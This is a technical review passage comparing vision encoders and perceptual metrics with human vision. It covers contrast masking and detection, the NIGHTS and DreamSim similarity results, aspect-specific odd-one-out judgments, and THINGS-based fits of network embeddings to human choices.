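A score well above zero can still mean very little. Suppose people need a contrast of 0.01 to see medium stripes and 0.08 to see fine ones. At 0.5, 1 and 2 times these thresholds, the medium stripes have contrasts of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02, and the fine stripes have contrasts of 0.04, 0.08 and 0.16. A pixel difference grows with contrast and ignores stripe width, so it ranks every fine pattern as more visible than every medium one. Its correlation with the threshold multiples is still 0.48. Raw pixels scored 0.47 in the real test, so an encoder's score is informative about vision only if it is higher than that.

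To test contrast matching, Cai and colleagues look for the contrast at which the encoder measures stripes of a new width as being as far from plain grey as reference stripes at 5 cycles per degree. The score is the typical error in log contrast, so lower is better. If the logarithms are base 10, an error of 0.3 means the encoder's match is typically off by a factor of two.

### Good agreement on masking, poor agreement on detection

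The table gives seven of the nine scores for a selection of models. DINOv2 is a family of encoders trained on photographs without labels. OpenCLIP is a collection of CLIP models, and the two in the table have the same design but different training data. SAM was trained to outline objects, and the Stable Diffusion encoder compresses images for an image generator.

| | Detection: grey stripes | Detection: red-green stripes | Detection: brightness | Detection: patch size | Masking by stripes | Masking by noise | Matching error |
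|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| DINOv2 (ViT-L/14 with registers) | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.26 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-2B data | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.35 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, OpenAI data | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| SAM (ViT-H) | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
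| Stable Diffusion 1.5 encoder | 0.35 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| ColorVideoVDP | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.26 |

All eight versions of DINOv2 beat raw pixels on both masking tests, scoring from 0.72 to 0.95 with striped masks and from 0.80 to 0.98 with noise. Most of them also beat ColorVideoVDP, which has a model of human vision built in. But only 17 of the 43 encoders beat raw pixels with striped masks. Training data seems to matter a great deal, since the same CLIP design scored 0.88 after training on one collection and 0.40 after training on another.

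Encoders do much worse on contrast detection. On grey stripes, seven of the eight DINOv2 versions scored below raw pixels, and only nine of the 43 encoders scored above them. This test may be a poor measure, since even ColorVideoVDP scored only 0.55. The brightness test is more informative. ColorVideoVDP scored 0.90 on it and the best encoder scored 0.63, because encoders lose sensitivity in dim images faster than people do. Cai and colleagues suspect this happens because the training photographs were mostly well exposed and held little information in their dark areas.

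The plotted curves show kinds of failure that the scores do not. DINOv2 and the Stable Diffusion encoder at least resemble people in being most sensitive to stripes of medium width. The sensitivity of OpenCLIP and SAM-2, a later version of SAM, changes erratically as the stripes get finer.

Cai and colleagues interpret the matching results as partial contrast constancy in DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, but the results support this only weakly. Only one encoder, the DINOv2 version in the table, had a smaller error than raw pixels (0.260 against 0.266). A pixel difference automatically has contrast constancy because it ignores stripe width at every contrast, but it can't reproduce the human curve at low contrast.

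It is not settled why masking is the exception. Cai and colleagues point out that photographs are full of patterns on top of other patterns but rarely contain a barely visible pattern on a blank background. They conjecture that training may therefore teach models to handle the first case but not the second. The measure may also contribute, because the angle depends on a change's size relative to the whole list of features, so a strong mask can shrink the effect of anything added to it.

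### Several properties, not one

Masking, detection and matching all belong to the lowest level of representation, but a model can be good at one and bad at another. Hammou, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision*, found the same split in 34 image and video quality metrics. The AlexNet version of LPIPS, which learned its weights from BAPPS, scored 0.88 and 0.84 on the two masking tests, among the best results for any metric, with no training on masking. On detection it scored 0.39, lower than a plain pixel difference (0.43). None of the 34 metrics reproduced both contrast constancy and the human curve at low contrast.

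SSIM and the pixel difference score almost the same on BAPPS, but SSIM scored only 0.06 in the detection test of Hammou and colleagues because it is far too sensitive to very fine stripes. A BAPPS score therefore does not establish that a metric agrees with human vision, even at a low level. The contrast test results also warrant some caution, because ColorVideoVDP scored 0.55 on detection in one study and 0.89 in the other, and the two studies used different image sizes and display settings.

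*JLD* (Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik, 2026) provides a more recent example of the same point, with a metric that has a much better distortion score. The metric takes the early features of a small DINOv2 encoder and keeps only the directions that most affect the encoder's final output. Saini and colleagues used human ratings to help choose settings, but not to train the metric. Its distances had a rank correlation of 0.877 with human ratings on TID2013 and 0.971 on another standard set of distorted photographs. It also shows masking, since it responded less to added stripes in regions with more local contrast (a correlation of −0.89). But it does not reproduce the human contrast sensitivity function, and its sensitivity peaks at coarser stripes than people's does. The part of the metric tested here is a straight-line distance, not an angle, so the choice of angle probably isn't the whole reason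 that encoders show masking.

Researchers can test a vision-language model by asking what it sees instead of measuring distances between its representations. Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity Function of Multimodal Vision-Language Models*, prefer asking because cosine similarity may be an unnatural measure of what a model perceives. They showed four small open models patches of noise and asked, in 25 wordings, whether the image contained a pattern. The sensitivity curve of Qwen2.5-VL-3B had a correlation of 0.85 with the human curve when answers were pooled over all the wordings, but the average correlation was −0.24 when each wording was scored separately. A curve that looks human only after pooling is poor evidence that the model sees as people do, though larger models may be more consistent across wordings.

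In *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data*, Mehmood, Shah and colleagues (2026) had six models compare pairs of images. Qwen's judgments were closest to people's on contrast, and GPT's were closest on overall preference. No model matched people on every attribute.

### Should an encoder share the eye's limits?

The detection failures arguably don't matter, because human thresholds partly reflect the blur of the eye's lens and the limited number of cells in the retina. An encoder has no lens or retina, and its training on ordinary photographs didn't require it to miss what people miss. Cai and colleagues say that they tested whether encoders share these traits and did not address whether they should.

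The objection is stronger because the tests in effect used differences that the training images could hardly contain. Ordinary image files store brightness in 256 steps, and the rounding errors are often larger than human detection thresholds. Cai and colleagues therefore had to modify the encoders to accept finer values before they could run the tests.

*Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) provides something close to a direct test of how much a model's input affects its alignment with people. It used a benchmark in which people see distorted pictures for a fifth of a second and sort them into 16 categories. A large CLIP model had an error consistency of 0.28 with people, who average 0.43 with one another. Blurring the model's input pictures raised this to 0.37 without any retraining. Filtering them with the human contrast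 sensitivity function for such brief glimpses gave almost the same result, 0.365. So more than half of the gap came from the model's input rather than its processing.

That may slightly overstate the case. Blurring also lowered the model's accuracy from 78 to 72 percent, exactly the human figure. Wolff and colleagues note that error consistency tends to peak when accuracies match, so some of the gain could come from the model making as many mistakes as humans do.

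The objection also applies to only part of the human curve. *The Contrast Sensitivity Function* (Hou, Lu and colleagues, 2021) attributes the curve to limits at stages from the eye's optics to the cells of the visual cortex. Lower sensitivity to coarse stripes helps people ignore gradual changes in lighting, and it could also help an encoder that has to recognise objects in sun and shade. A missing lens also wouldn't explain why OpenCLIP's sensitivity varies erratically from one stripe width to the next.

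*Unaltered Perception of Suprathreshold Contrast in Early Glaucoma Despite Sensitivity Loss* reports that people with glaucoma needed more contrast to detect a pattern in the damaged parts of their visual field, but judged clearly visible patterns much as healthy people did. An encoder whose detection thresholds differ from people's could likewise represent visible contrast as people do. The matching test checks for this, and 42 of the 43 encoders did no better on it than raw pixels.

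## Similarity of whole images, overall and by named aspect

Small patches and striped patterns leave out much of what people notice when they compare two photographs, such as the position, orientation and number of objects. *DreamSim* (Fu, Tamir and colleagues, 2023) introduces a dataset, NIGHTS, to test similarity between the level of the distortions in BAPPS and that of comparisons between different kinds of object. It also presents a metric fitted to NIGHTS, also called DreamSim.

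### The NIGHTS choices

Fu and colleagues made their images with Stable Diffusion, a program that generates pictures from text. Each item has three images generated from the same prompt, which names a single category. All three might show lobsters, for example, but differ in pose, colour, camera angle or the number of lobsters. One image is the reference, and people say which of the other two is more similar to it.

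The researchers wanted automatic judgments that everyone shares. They started with 100,000 triplets, collected votes in ten rounds, and dropped any triplet on which voters disagreed. This left 20,019 triplets, with an average of seven matching votes and a minimum of six. The partial-credit score therefore becomes plain accuracy, and the human score is 100 percent by construction. A few labels may still be accidental, since a triplet that divides people evenly has about a 3 percent chance of getting six matching votes (2 × 0.5⁶).

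As a check, Fu and colleagues added a same-or-different task like the one in BAPPS. Here too, metrics that predicted the choices well tended to predict which images people confused.

| Metric | Agreement with people on NIGHTS (%) |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 |
| Pixel difference (PSNR) | 57.1 |
| SSIM | 57.3 |
| LPIPS | 70.7 |
| CLIP | 83.1 |
| DISTS | 86.0 |
| OpenCLIP | 87.6 |
| DINO | 90.1 |
| DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP combined | 90.8 |
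| DreamSim | 96.2 |

DINO is a predecessor of DINOv2, and DISTS is a metric fitted to human judgments of low-level distortions. DISTS beats CLIP, even though CLIP learned from captions what pictures contain. Knowledge of categories probably helps little here because all three images in a triplet belong to the same category.

DreamSim joins the embeddings of DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP and adjusts them with a small set of extra weights, equal to less than 1 percent of each encoder's parameters. Training minimises the loss

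L = max(0, 0.05 − (d_other − d_chosen))

where each d is 1 minus the cosine similarity to the reference. If the image that people chose is at a distance of 0.30 and the other is at 0.32, the loss is 0.03. It falls to zero once the chosen image is closer by at least 0.05.

### What DreamSim weighs

Fu and colleagues removed one property at a time from the images and counted how often DreamSim's choice stayed the same. Flipping the reference image from left to right changed the choice least often. Removing colour, shading or structure changed it more often, and replacing the foreground with noise changed it more often than replacing the background.

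Fu and colleagues also compared several metrics on 10,000 random triplets of ordinary photographs. LPIPS made the same choice as a simple comparison of colours 65.3 percent of the time, DreamSim 58.4 percent and OpenCLIP 54.1 percent. For a comparison of how much of the picture each kind of object filled, the rates were 58.7 percent for DreamSim, 55.1 percent for OpenCLIP and 53.8 percent for LPIPS. DreamSim is therefore more sensitive to colour than OpenCLIP and more sensitive to objects than LPIPS, though the differences are small. These figures describe only the metrics, and Fu and colleagues note that people may weigh these attributes differently.

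On NIGHTS itself, comparing foreground colours alone matched DreamSim's choices 71.7 percent of the time. DreamSim disagrees with people on only about 4 percent of triplets, so foreground colour must match people's choices on roughly 68 percent or more, which is close to LPIPS's score. This result gives some support to Croce and colleagues' description of NIGHTS as "of limited difficulty".

Fitting to NIGHTS also raised most encoders' agreement with people on BAPPS but lowered it on THINGS, which compares different kinds of object. Fu and colleagues suggest that when people judge automatically, they attend more to appearance than to category. NIGHTS can't establish this, because the category never varies within a triplet. The fitting didn't reward the encoders for preserving the distances between categories.

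### Better classifiers and rated photographs

*The challenge of representation learning* (Günther, Marelli and Petilli, 2023) tested whether progress in image classification had brought models closer to human similarity ratings. The study used 3,000 pairs of ImageNet photographs. People saw several pairs at a time and picked the most and least similar, and the researchers converted these picks into a score for each pair. They then compared the scores with the cosine similarities from every layer of 26 classifiers released between 2012 and 2019.

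A layer of GoogLeNet, a 2015 network that classifies 66.3 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly, matched the human scores best, with a rank correlation of 0.774. The most accurate classifier in the study, a 2017 network at 79.6 percent, did not come first on any measure. Across five kinds of human data, Günther and colleagues found no improvement since GoogLeNet and the 2014 network VGG-M.

Two of the five measures were based on response times. One was how quickly people could tell two images apart, and the other was how much one image sped up their response to the next. No layer had a correlation stronger than 0.231 with the first or −0.128 with the second. The layer with the best average rank on the ratings did poorly on the response times, so even within one study, the best model depended on how the researchers measured similarity.

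Günther and colleagues tentatively suggest that training may reward attention to fine details at the expense of overall appearance, because a classifier is penalized equally for mistaking one species of salamander for another and for mistaking a salamander for a toaster. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) provides some support. In that study, networks trained with very broad labels matched human similarity judgments better than all the pretrained networks in the comparison, including CLIP and DINO. However, those judgments concerned kinds of object, so they don't test the explanation directly.

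The study covered only classifiers from 2019 or earlier. The NIGHTS results include newer kinds of encoder, and larger models are not reliably better there either. The large version of OpenCLIP scored 85.9 percent, compared with 87.6 percent for a smaller one, and CLIP showed a similar drop. But larger versions of MAE, an encoder trained to fill in hidden parts of images, did slightly better than smaller ones.

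### Tuning encoders on human judgments

If NIGHTS captures something general about human vision, tuning an encoder on it might also help with other tasks. In *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024) tuned five encoders and a combination of three on NIGHTS, using DreamSim's loss, and compared the tuned versions with the originals.

| Task | Effect of tuning on NIGHTS |
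|---|---|
| Counting objects | Error fell in 35 of 36 comparisons |
| Finding the same garment in another photograph | Accuracy rose for all five encoders and the combination |
| Outlining objects and regions | Scores rose in 16 of 20 comparisons |
| Estimating depth | Scores improved in 27 of 36 comparisons |
| Classifying natural images | Accuracy fell in 35 of 42 comparisons |

Some of these effects were large. After tuning, CLIP ranked the matching garment first 8.6 percent of the time, up from 4.6 percent, but DINOv2's accuracy at distinguishing pet breeds fell from 95.9 to 89.7 percent. Sundaram and colleagues suggest that tuning harms such fine distinctions because images that look alike may belong to different classes. The tuned encoders were better at finding example images to help a vision-language model classify new ones.

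Sundaram and colleagues estimated the number of objects in an image from the images with the closest embeddings. On one set of simple rendered scenes, tuning reduced CLIP's average error from 1.09 to 0.81 objects. But when they trained a linear classifier to predict the number from the embeddings, tuning lowered accuracy on these scenes for four of the five encoders and for the combination. They point out that classification accuracy counts a near miss as completely wrong. Another possibility is that tuning gave number more weight in the distances between embeddings without adding any information about it. If so, the tuned encoder compares images more as people do, but its embeddings don't necessarily contain more information about them.

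The level of the judgments made a clear difference. Sundaram and colleagues repeated the tuning with equal numbers of triplets from BAPPS, THINGS and a set built from ImageNet categories. For counting and for finding garments, tuning on NIGHTS helped most, BAPPS and the ImageNet set changed little, and THINGS made the encoders worse. NIGHTS was also best for outlining and depth. But on a set of classification tasks, the untuned encoder usually did best, and tuning on BAPPS or the ImageNet set often lowered performance less than tuning on NIGHTS.

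Each dataset also has its own images, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the human judgments. The number of objects varies within many NIGHTS triplets, which may be why the dataset helps with counting. One of the encoders had already trained on generated images and still improved at counting and finding garments, so exposure to such images is probably not the whole explanation. With further tuning, performance on the garment task rose quickly, then declined after about 1,000 training steps, though it stayed above the original encoder's.

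### A different odd one out for each aspect

For NIGHTS, people judged only which image was more similar, with no aspect specified. Wang and colleagues collected about 1.04 million votes on 24,342 image triplets, asking which image was the odd one out in a specific aspect, such as pose, colour or background. Each triplet has about ten of these questions, plus one about which image looks most different overall. Five people answered each question, and they could also say that they couldn't tell.

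A language model wrote the three prompts for each triplet, with instructions to make each image the odd one out in some respects. The instructions include this example of a golden retriever in a park:

| Aspect | Image A | Image B | Image C | Odd one out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's pose | Lying down | Sitting | Sitting | A |
| Grass | Tall | Short | Short | A |
| Light | Sunny | Overcast | Sunny | B |
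| Camera | Eye level | Low | Eye level | B |
| Trees | Green | Green | Orange | C |
| Background focus | Sharp | Sharp | Blurred | C |

An ordinary metric gives each pair of images a single similarity score, so it picks the same odd one out in a triplet for every aspect. Picking A for pose requires B and C to have the highest score, while picking B for lighting requires A and C to have it, and one set of scores can't do both. If each image is the odd one out for two of the six aspects, the metric is right for only those two, the same as chance. Real triplets are less evenly balanced, so a fixed metric can do somewhat better.

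Wang and colleagues' own metric takes the name of the aspect as an input. They built it by tuning an open vision-language model on the human votes. For each triplet, the model's three pairwise similarities become probabilities:

p(A is odd) = exp(s_BC / τ) / [exp(s_BC / τ) + exp(s_AC / τ) + exp(s_AB / τ)]

Here s_BC is the similarity of B and C in the named aspect, and τ controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect the probabilities. If s_BC is 0.80, the other two similarities are 0.70 and τ is 0.05, the model gives A a 79 percent chance of being the odd one out. Training moves these probabilities towards the share of human votes each image received.

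The table gives the main results, scored with partial credit. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated each pair's similarity in the named aspect from 0 to 10.

| | All questions (%) | "Overall" questions only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| LPIPS | 46.2 | 53.9 |
| DreamSim | 50.5 | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.5 | – |
| Open model before tuning | 58.3 | 60.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.4 | – |
| Tuned metric, images embedded separately | 64.1 | 66.5 |
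| Tuned metric, images processed together | 64.7 | – |
| Human consensus | 67.5 | – |

Gemini appears to be nine points below people, but most of that gap comes from counting each person's agreement with their own vote, which also inflates the human score on BAPPS. With at most five votes per question, removing this self-agreement lowers human consensus from 67.5 percent to 59.4 percent or less, since (5 × 0.675 − 1) / 4 = 0.594. Gemini therefore predicts a random person's answer about as well as another person does, and the tuned metric does so better. When Gemini was given all three images at once, as the raters were, it reached 62.0 percent. Models can still improve, because one that always chose the majority answer would score above 67.5 percent.

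A second test shows a more convincing gap between people and models. People compared the outputs of 17 programs for tasks such as image editing and three-dimensional reconstruction, and said which of two outputs was closer to a reference in a named aspect. Human consensus was about 89 percent, and would probably still be above 80 with self-agreement removed. The tuned metric scored 79.3, GPT-5.4 73.7 and Gemini 70.7. DreamSim scored 72.9 without the aspect as input, perhaps because one program's output is often closer to the reference in most respects.

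The tuned metric doesn't fully separate the aspects either. When Wang and colleagues asked it to compare images by number of objects, it rated a picture of two ducks as more similar to other pictures of two ducks than to pictures of two of something else.

### Is one overall number enough?

Critics object that a single similarity score combines different aspects of similarity, so two observers can agree on the score for different reasons. Defenders usually reply that overall judgments are stable enough to predict regardless of the reasons behind them.

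There is good evidence that overall similarity judgments are stable. In *Inverse MDS*, judgments of the similarity among a set of shapes correlated at 0.93 between sessions on different days, and three ways of collecting them gave similar results. Overall judgments also carry over between datasets. Wang and colleagues' tuning raised the open model's score on NIGHTS from 87.9 to 94.0 percent without using any NIGHTS triplets. Overall judgments are enough for some purposes, such as image retrieval. When Fu and colleagues showed people the images that five metrics had retrieved as most similar to a given picture, people preferred DreamSim's results most often.

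The reply is weaker when the score is used as evidence about representation. If one image is closer to the reference in both colour and pose, a person who attends to colour and a person who attends to pose will both choose it. If colour and pose favour different images, they will disagree, and the NIGHTS filter will drop the triplet. So the filter probably favours triplets where people choose the same image whichever aspect they attend to. A model could score well on these while weighing colour and pose quite differently from people.

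DreamSim's results fit this account. On Wang and colleagues' questions about overall similarity, it comes within 1.4 points of a metric trained on that dataset, but across all the questions it falls 13.6 points behind. The triplets exaggerate the problem because their design makes the aspects conflict more than they would in ordinary photographs.

Metrics that agree with people can differ in how well they withstand small changes to the pixels. Croce and colleagues made such changes to NIGHTS images to mislead each metric. Agreement with people fell from 86.6 to 8.6 percent for a metric trained to imitate DreamSim, but only from 95.0 to 87.2 percent for a version of CLIP that had been made robust to such changes and then tuned on NIGHTS.

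People also differ in how much weight they give each aspect of an image. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026) predicted which of three faces a person would call the odd one out. A model of the average person was right 58.8 percent of the time. Its accuracy rose to 65.0 percent after it used 20 of the person's own choices to estimate how much weight that person gave each dimension of the faces. Some of the disagreement that a noise ceiling treats as noise is therefore a consistent difference between people, which a model fitted to the average can't capture.

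The aspects that matter when people compare images also depend on what other images they see. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser et al., 2026) gives the example of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model with fixed similarities grouped the two vehicles and chose the dog as the odd one out. People who saw the three images beside a picture of a deer grouped the two with animals and chose the canoe. Training a model to adjust its similarities to the context image improved its predictions of human choices by up to 15 percent over a model that ignored context. The improvement also appeared in encoders already tuned to human similarity judgments, so improving the fixed similarities had not removed the need for context.

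## Odd-one-out judgments of objects

Unlike a NIGHTS triplet, a triplet in the THINGS odd-one-out data shows three different objects, such as a cat, a dog and a candelabra. A model's agreement with people therefore depends mostly on how it relates different kinds of objects. Researchers still use the dataset to test semantic similarity. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), for example, vision models with higher THINGS scores also tended to be easier for people to interpret.

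### Collecting the judgments

Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023), in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, collected 4.7 million judgments of 1,854 objects, each shown in one photograph. The objects include animals, vehicles, food, body parts and substances such as sand. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw three photographs side by side and clicked on the odd one out, typically within three seconds. The instructions told them to focus on the object but did not define what makes one odd. The researchers dropped about 15 percent of the responses, from workers who answered too fast, clicked too repetitively or gave inconsistent details about themselves, which left 12,340 people.

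The 1,854 objects can form 1.06 billion triplets. The judgments cover less than half a percent of these, and most of the covered triplets were judged only once. Hebart and colleagues therefore spread the sampling evenly over pairs. An average pair of objects appears in about eight triplets. The pair's similarity is people's tendency to keep the two together, whatever the third object is.

The noise ceiling of about 68 percent is the rate at which one person's answer matches the majority's choice, measured on sets of 1,000 triplets that many people judged. Two people picked at random agree less often. If 68 percent choose the most popular object and the rest split evenly between the other two, two people agree with probability 0.68² + 2 × 0.16², or 51 percent. The true figure lies between 51 and 68 percent, depending on how the votes are distributed. A model that scores 60 percent may therefore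 agree with a random person about as often as a second person would.

People are more consistent with themselves than with each other. When a triplet came up again within the same task, they gave the same answer 86 percent of the time. Hebart and colleagues treat this figure as an upper bound, because people saw the triplet again after fewer than two dozen others and may have remembered their first answer. Still, the gap suggests that much of the disagreement between people comes from individual differences rather than careless clicking.

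### From similarities to choices

Wang and colleagues' aspect-based metric turns pairwise similarities into choice probabilities with a softmax rule, and researchers apply the same rule to THINGS. The rule divides each similarity by a temperature T and raises e to the result. An object's chance of being the odd one out is the exponential for the other two objects divided by the sum of all three exponentials. Suppose a model gives the cat and the dog a similarity of 0.6, the cat and the candelabra 0.3, and the dog and the candelabra 0.2, with T at 0.1. The exponentials are e⁶, e³ and e², or about 403, 20 and 7, which sum to about 431. The candelabra has a 94 percent chance of being the odd one out, the dog about 5 percent and the cat about 2 percent.

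If T rises to 0.3, the same similarities give 61, 23 and 16 percent. The most likely answer stays the same at any temperature, so T has no effect on an accuracy score. T matters when researchers use a model to simulate human answers, because it determines how often the simulated people disagree.

Zero-shot reading uses the embeddings as they are. Linear probing first multiplies each embedding x by a matrix W, which can stretch, shrink and mix the numbers in it. The similarity of objects a and b is then

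s_ab = (W x_a) · (W x_b)

The fit looks for the W that minimises

−(1/n) Σ log p(the person's choice) + λ R(W)

where the sum runs over the n training triplets. In the example with T at 0.1, the triplet adds 0.07 to the sum if the person picked the candelabra and 3.07 if the person picked the dog, so the choices that the model considers unlikely have the most influence on W. R(W) penalises extreme transformations, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

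This adjustment is very flexible. W has about a million entries for an encoder that produces 1,024 numbers per image, and almost 17 million for one that produces 4,096, which is more than three times the number of human judgments. Researchers guard against memorisation by testing the fitted model on objects that were in none of the training triplets.

### Scale, training data and objective

Muttenthaler and colleagues scored more than 70 pretrained networks in both ways, using an earlier release of 1.46 million THINGS judgments. The newest networks date from about 2022, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the comparisons between kinds of training still matter. The table gives some of the scores, in percent. ViT stands for vision transformer, and the letter after it indicates the size.

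| Network and training | ImageNet accuracy | THINGS, zero-shot | THINGS, linear probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet labels | 56.5 | 50.5 | 53.8 |
| NASNet-L, ImageNet labels | 80.8 | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 76.9 | 50.9 | 56.0 |
| ResNet-50, SimCLR (no labels) | 69.7 | 47.3 | 56.4 |
| ResNet-50, Barlow Twins (no labels) | 71.8 | 42.4 | 50.5 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet labels | 77.7 | 38.3 | 50.5 |
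| ViT-B/16, larger ImageNet-21K collection | 83.8 | 44.6 | 56.5 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, images with captions | 83.9 | 46.7 | 60.6 |
| ViT-G/14, three billion labelled images | 89.0 | 53.9 | 61.2 |
| Guessing | – | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Noise ceiling | – | 67.2 | 67.2 |

Bigger networks and better classifiers did not reliably agree more with people. AlexNet and NASNet-L differ by 24 points in ImageNet accuracy but by only about one point in zero-shot agreement with people. The triplet format does not explain this result. Muttenthaler and colleagues built a control task in which two images came from one broad category and the third from another, so that the category labels determined the right answer. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to do better on this task, with a correlation of 0.70.

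The training data made more difference. ViT-B/16 gained about six points on both measures when it was trained on ImageNet-21K instead of the standard collection, but the larger ViT-L/16 scored just over 51 percent after probing with either collection. Networks trained on EcoSet, a collection of photographs meant to make networks more like human vision, agreed with people less than ImageNet networks did. The best probing scores, about 60 to 61.5 percent, came from networks trained on captioned images or on three billion labelled ones. The captioned collections ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images, but their size made little difference to the scores, so Muttenthaler and colleagues doubted that more data alone would close the remaining gap.

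The training objective, the quantity that training optimizes, also had a large effect. Two ResNet-50 networks trained on the same photographs with different classification losses both reached about 78 percent on ImageNet, but without fitting, one scored 45.8 percent on THINGS and the other 52.8. Among methods that use no labels, SimCLR matched human judgments better than Barlow Twins, even though it was the worse classifier. SimCLR pulls altered copies of one photograph together and pushes different photographs apart, while Barlow Twins has no step that pushes different photographs apart.

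Learning to generate images seems to bring no advantage on odd-one-out tasks. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) cite a 2024 finding by Linhardt and colleagues that latent diffusion models, a common type of image generator, do no better than ImageNet classifiers on these tasks. Chang Ortega and colleagues also warn that comparisons between existing networks usually confound the training objective with design, size and training data. In their experiment, they changed only the balance between classifying images and modelling what images look like. Agreement with people peaked at a mixture of the two on all six tests, but none was an odd-one-out task, so it is unknown whether the same holds for THINGS.

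Two networks can swap ranks in how human-like they are when their embeddings are fitted to human judgments (probing) rather than used unchanged (zero-shot). CLIP ViT-L/14 scored almost four points below AlexNet zero-shot but almost seven points above it after probing. So the claim that training on captions makes a network judge objects more like people depends on probing. The best layer to use also depends on the method. In standard classifiers, the final class scores agreed better with people zero-shot, but the layer before them nearly always agreed better after probing.

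Models matched people's choices less often for some kinds of object than for others. To identify these kinds, Muttenthaler and colleagues used VICE, a method that describes each object by 45 numbers fitted to people's choices. Each number corresponds to a property that seems to matter to people, such as being an animal. The researchers kept only triplets that VICE predicted correctly, so that a perfect model could score 100 percent. They then grouped the triplets by the property on which the two objects people paired together scored highest.

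Networks captured food and animals well, but did poorly on sports equipment and on objects associated with royalty. Sports equipment may be hard because objects like a ball and a racket are similar in use more than in appearance. Networks trained on captioned images or on three billion images did much better on sports equipment than the rest. On vehicles, however, the networks trained on captioned images were among the worst before fitting, behind ResNets trained only on ImageNet.

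Models also seem to agree only partly with people on other tasks. In *Aligned Machine* (2026), multimodal embedding models agreed with people on 58.5 to 63.5 percent of 100 comparisons between images. That is too few comparisons to rank the models with any confidence, and the percentages are not on the same scale as THINGS scores.

### Can the score identify the right model?

The network with the highest probing score may not have the most human-like representation. In simulations by Avitan and Golan, fitted scores often failed to identify the source of artificial choices, and the details of the simulations help explain why.

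Avitan and Golan first fitted 20 networks to 4.5 million of the human choices, varying how much the fit could change each network's embedding. In the table, "rescaling" means the fit could only reweight each number in the embedding, while the full matrix could also mix the numbers.

| Network | No fitting (%) | Rescaling (%) | Full matrix (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 47.8 | 55.8 | 59.6 |
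| ViT-L/16 classifier | 53.7 | 55.6 | 59.3 |
| SimCLR-L | 38.8 | 51.0 | 56.9 |
| DINOv2-L | 41.3 | 52.8 | 56.5 |
| VGG-19 | 46.8 | 52.1 | 55.7 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 36.9 | 39.9 | 50.7 |
| Average of all 20 | 43.2 | 49.4 | 55.5 |

Fitting helped every network and narrowed the gap between the best and worst from 17 points to 9. SimCLR-L, which was trained without labels, went from well below VGG-19 to slightly above it. After fitting, the best network was still about eight points below the noise ceiling of 67.8 percent, roughly three-quarters of the way from guessing to the ceiling.

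To make the artificial answers as noisy as human ones, Avitan and Golan adjusted each fitted network's temperature until the probability of its most likely answer averaged 67.8 percent over 1,000 triplets. Each network then produced one answer per new random triplet by sampling from its probabilities, much as most THINGS triplets have one answer from one person.

They then refitted all 20 networks to these answers and tested them on objects outside the training set. They ran 600 such simulations at each of 18 dataset sizes, 30 for each source network. Random guessing would identify the right source 5 percent of the time.

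The success rate was below 80 percent with 4.2 million training triplets, below 50 percent with the 100,000 of a typical small-scale experiment, and below 20 percent with a few thousand. Adding ten more networks lowered the upper limit to about 70 percent.

Identifying only the true source's type of training or broad design was not much easier. With 4.2 million triplets, the best-scoring network had the same type of training (labels, no labels or captions) as the true source only about 74 percent of the time. It had the same broad design, convolutional network or transformer, about 70 percent of the time. This weakens the evidence that training on captions produces more human-like representations, because that evidence relies on the same kind of fitted score.

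To test whether networks with longer embeddings come first only because W has more entries to adjust, Avitan and Golan reduced every embedding to 500 numbers. Identification did not improve. It failed more often for networks whose distances between objects changed more in the fit, measured as 1 minus the correlation between the distances before and after fitting to people. The change was 0.17 for CLIP ResNet-50, which often came first on other networks' answers, and 0.55 for EfficientNet-B7, which the method often failed to identify.

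A likely explanation is that fitting pulls all the networks towards the same human-like pattern. Answers from the fitted EfficientNet-B7 then reflect that pattern rather than the network's original distances. CLIP ResNet-50 starts close to the pattern and needs only a small adjustment to match it. The original EfficientNet-B7 has to relearn a large transformation from noisy answers, so it can do worse than CLIP on data from its own fitted version.

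The number of independent directions in the fitted embedding also mattered. Avitan and Golan estimated it as

(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

where λᵢ is the variance along direction i. If ten directions share the variance equally, the result is 10, and if one direction has nearly all of it, the result is close to 1. Networks with higher values after fitting were harder to identify. The value was 16 for CLIP ResNet-50 and 218 for EfficientNet-B7.

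The shift towards a common pattern probably also explains why networks become harder to tell apart as they predict human choices better. Without fitting, each network keeps its own distances, which make it easy to recognise but match human choices poorly.

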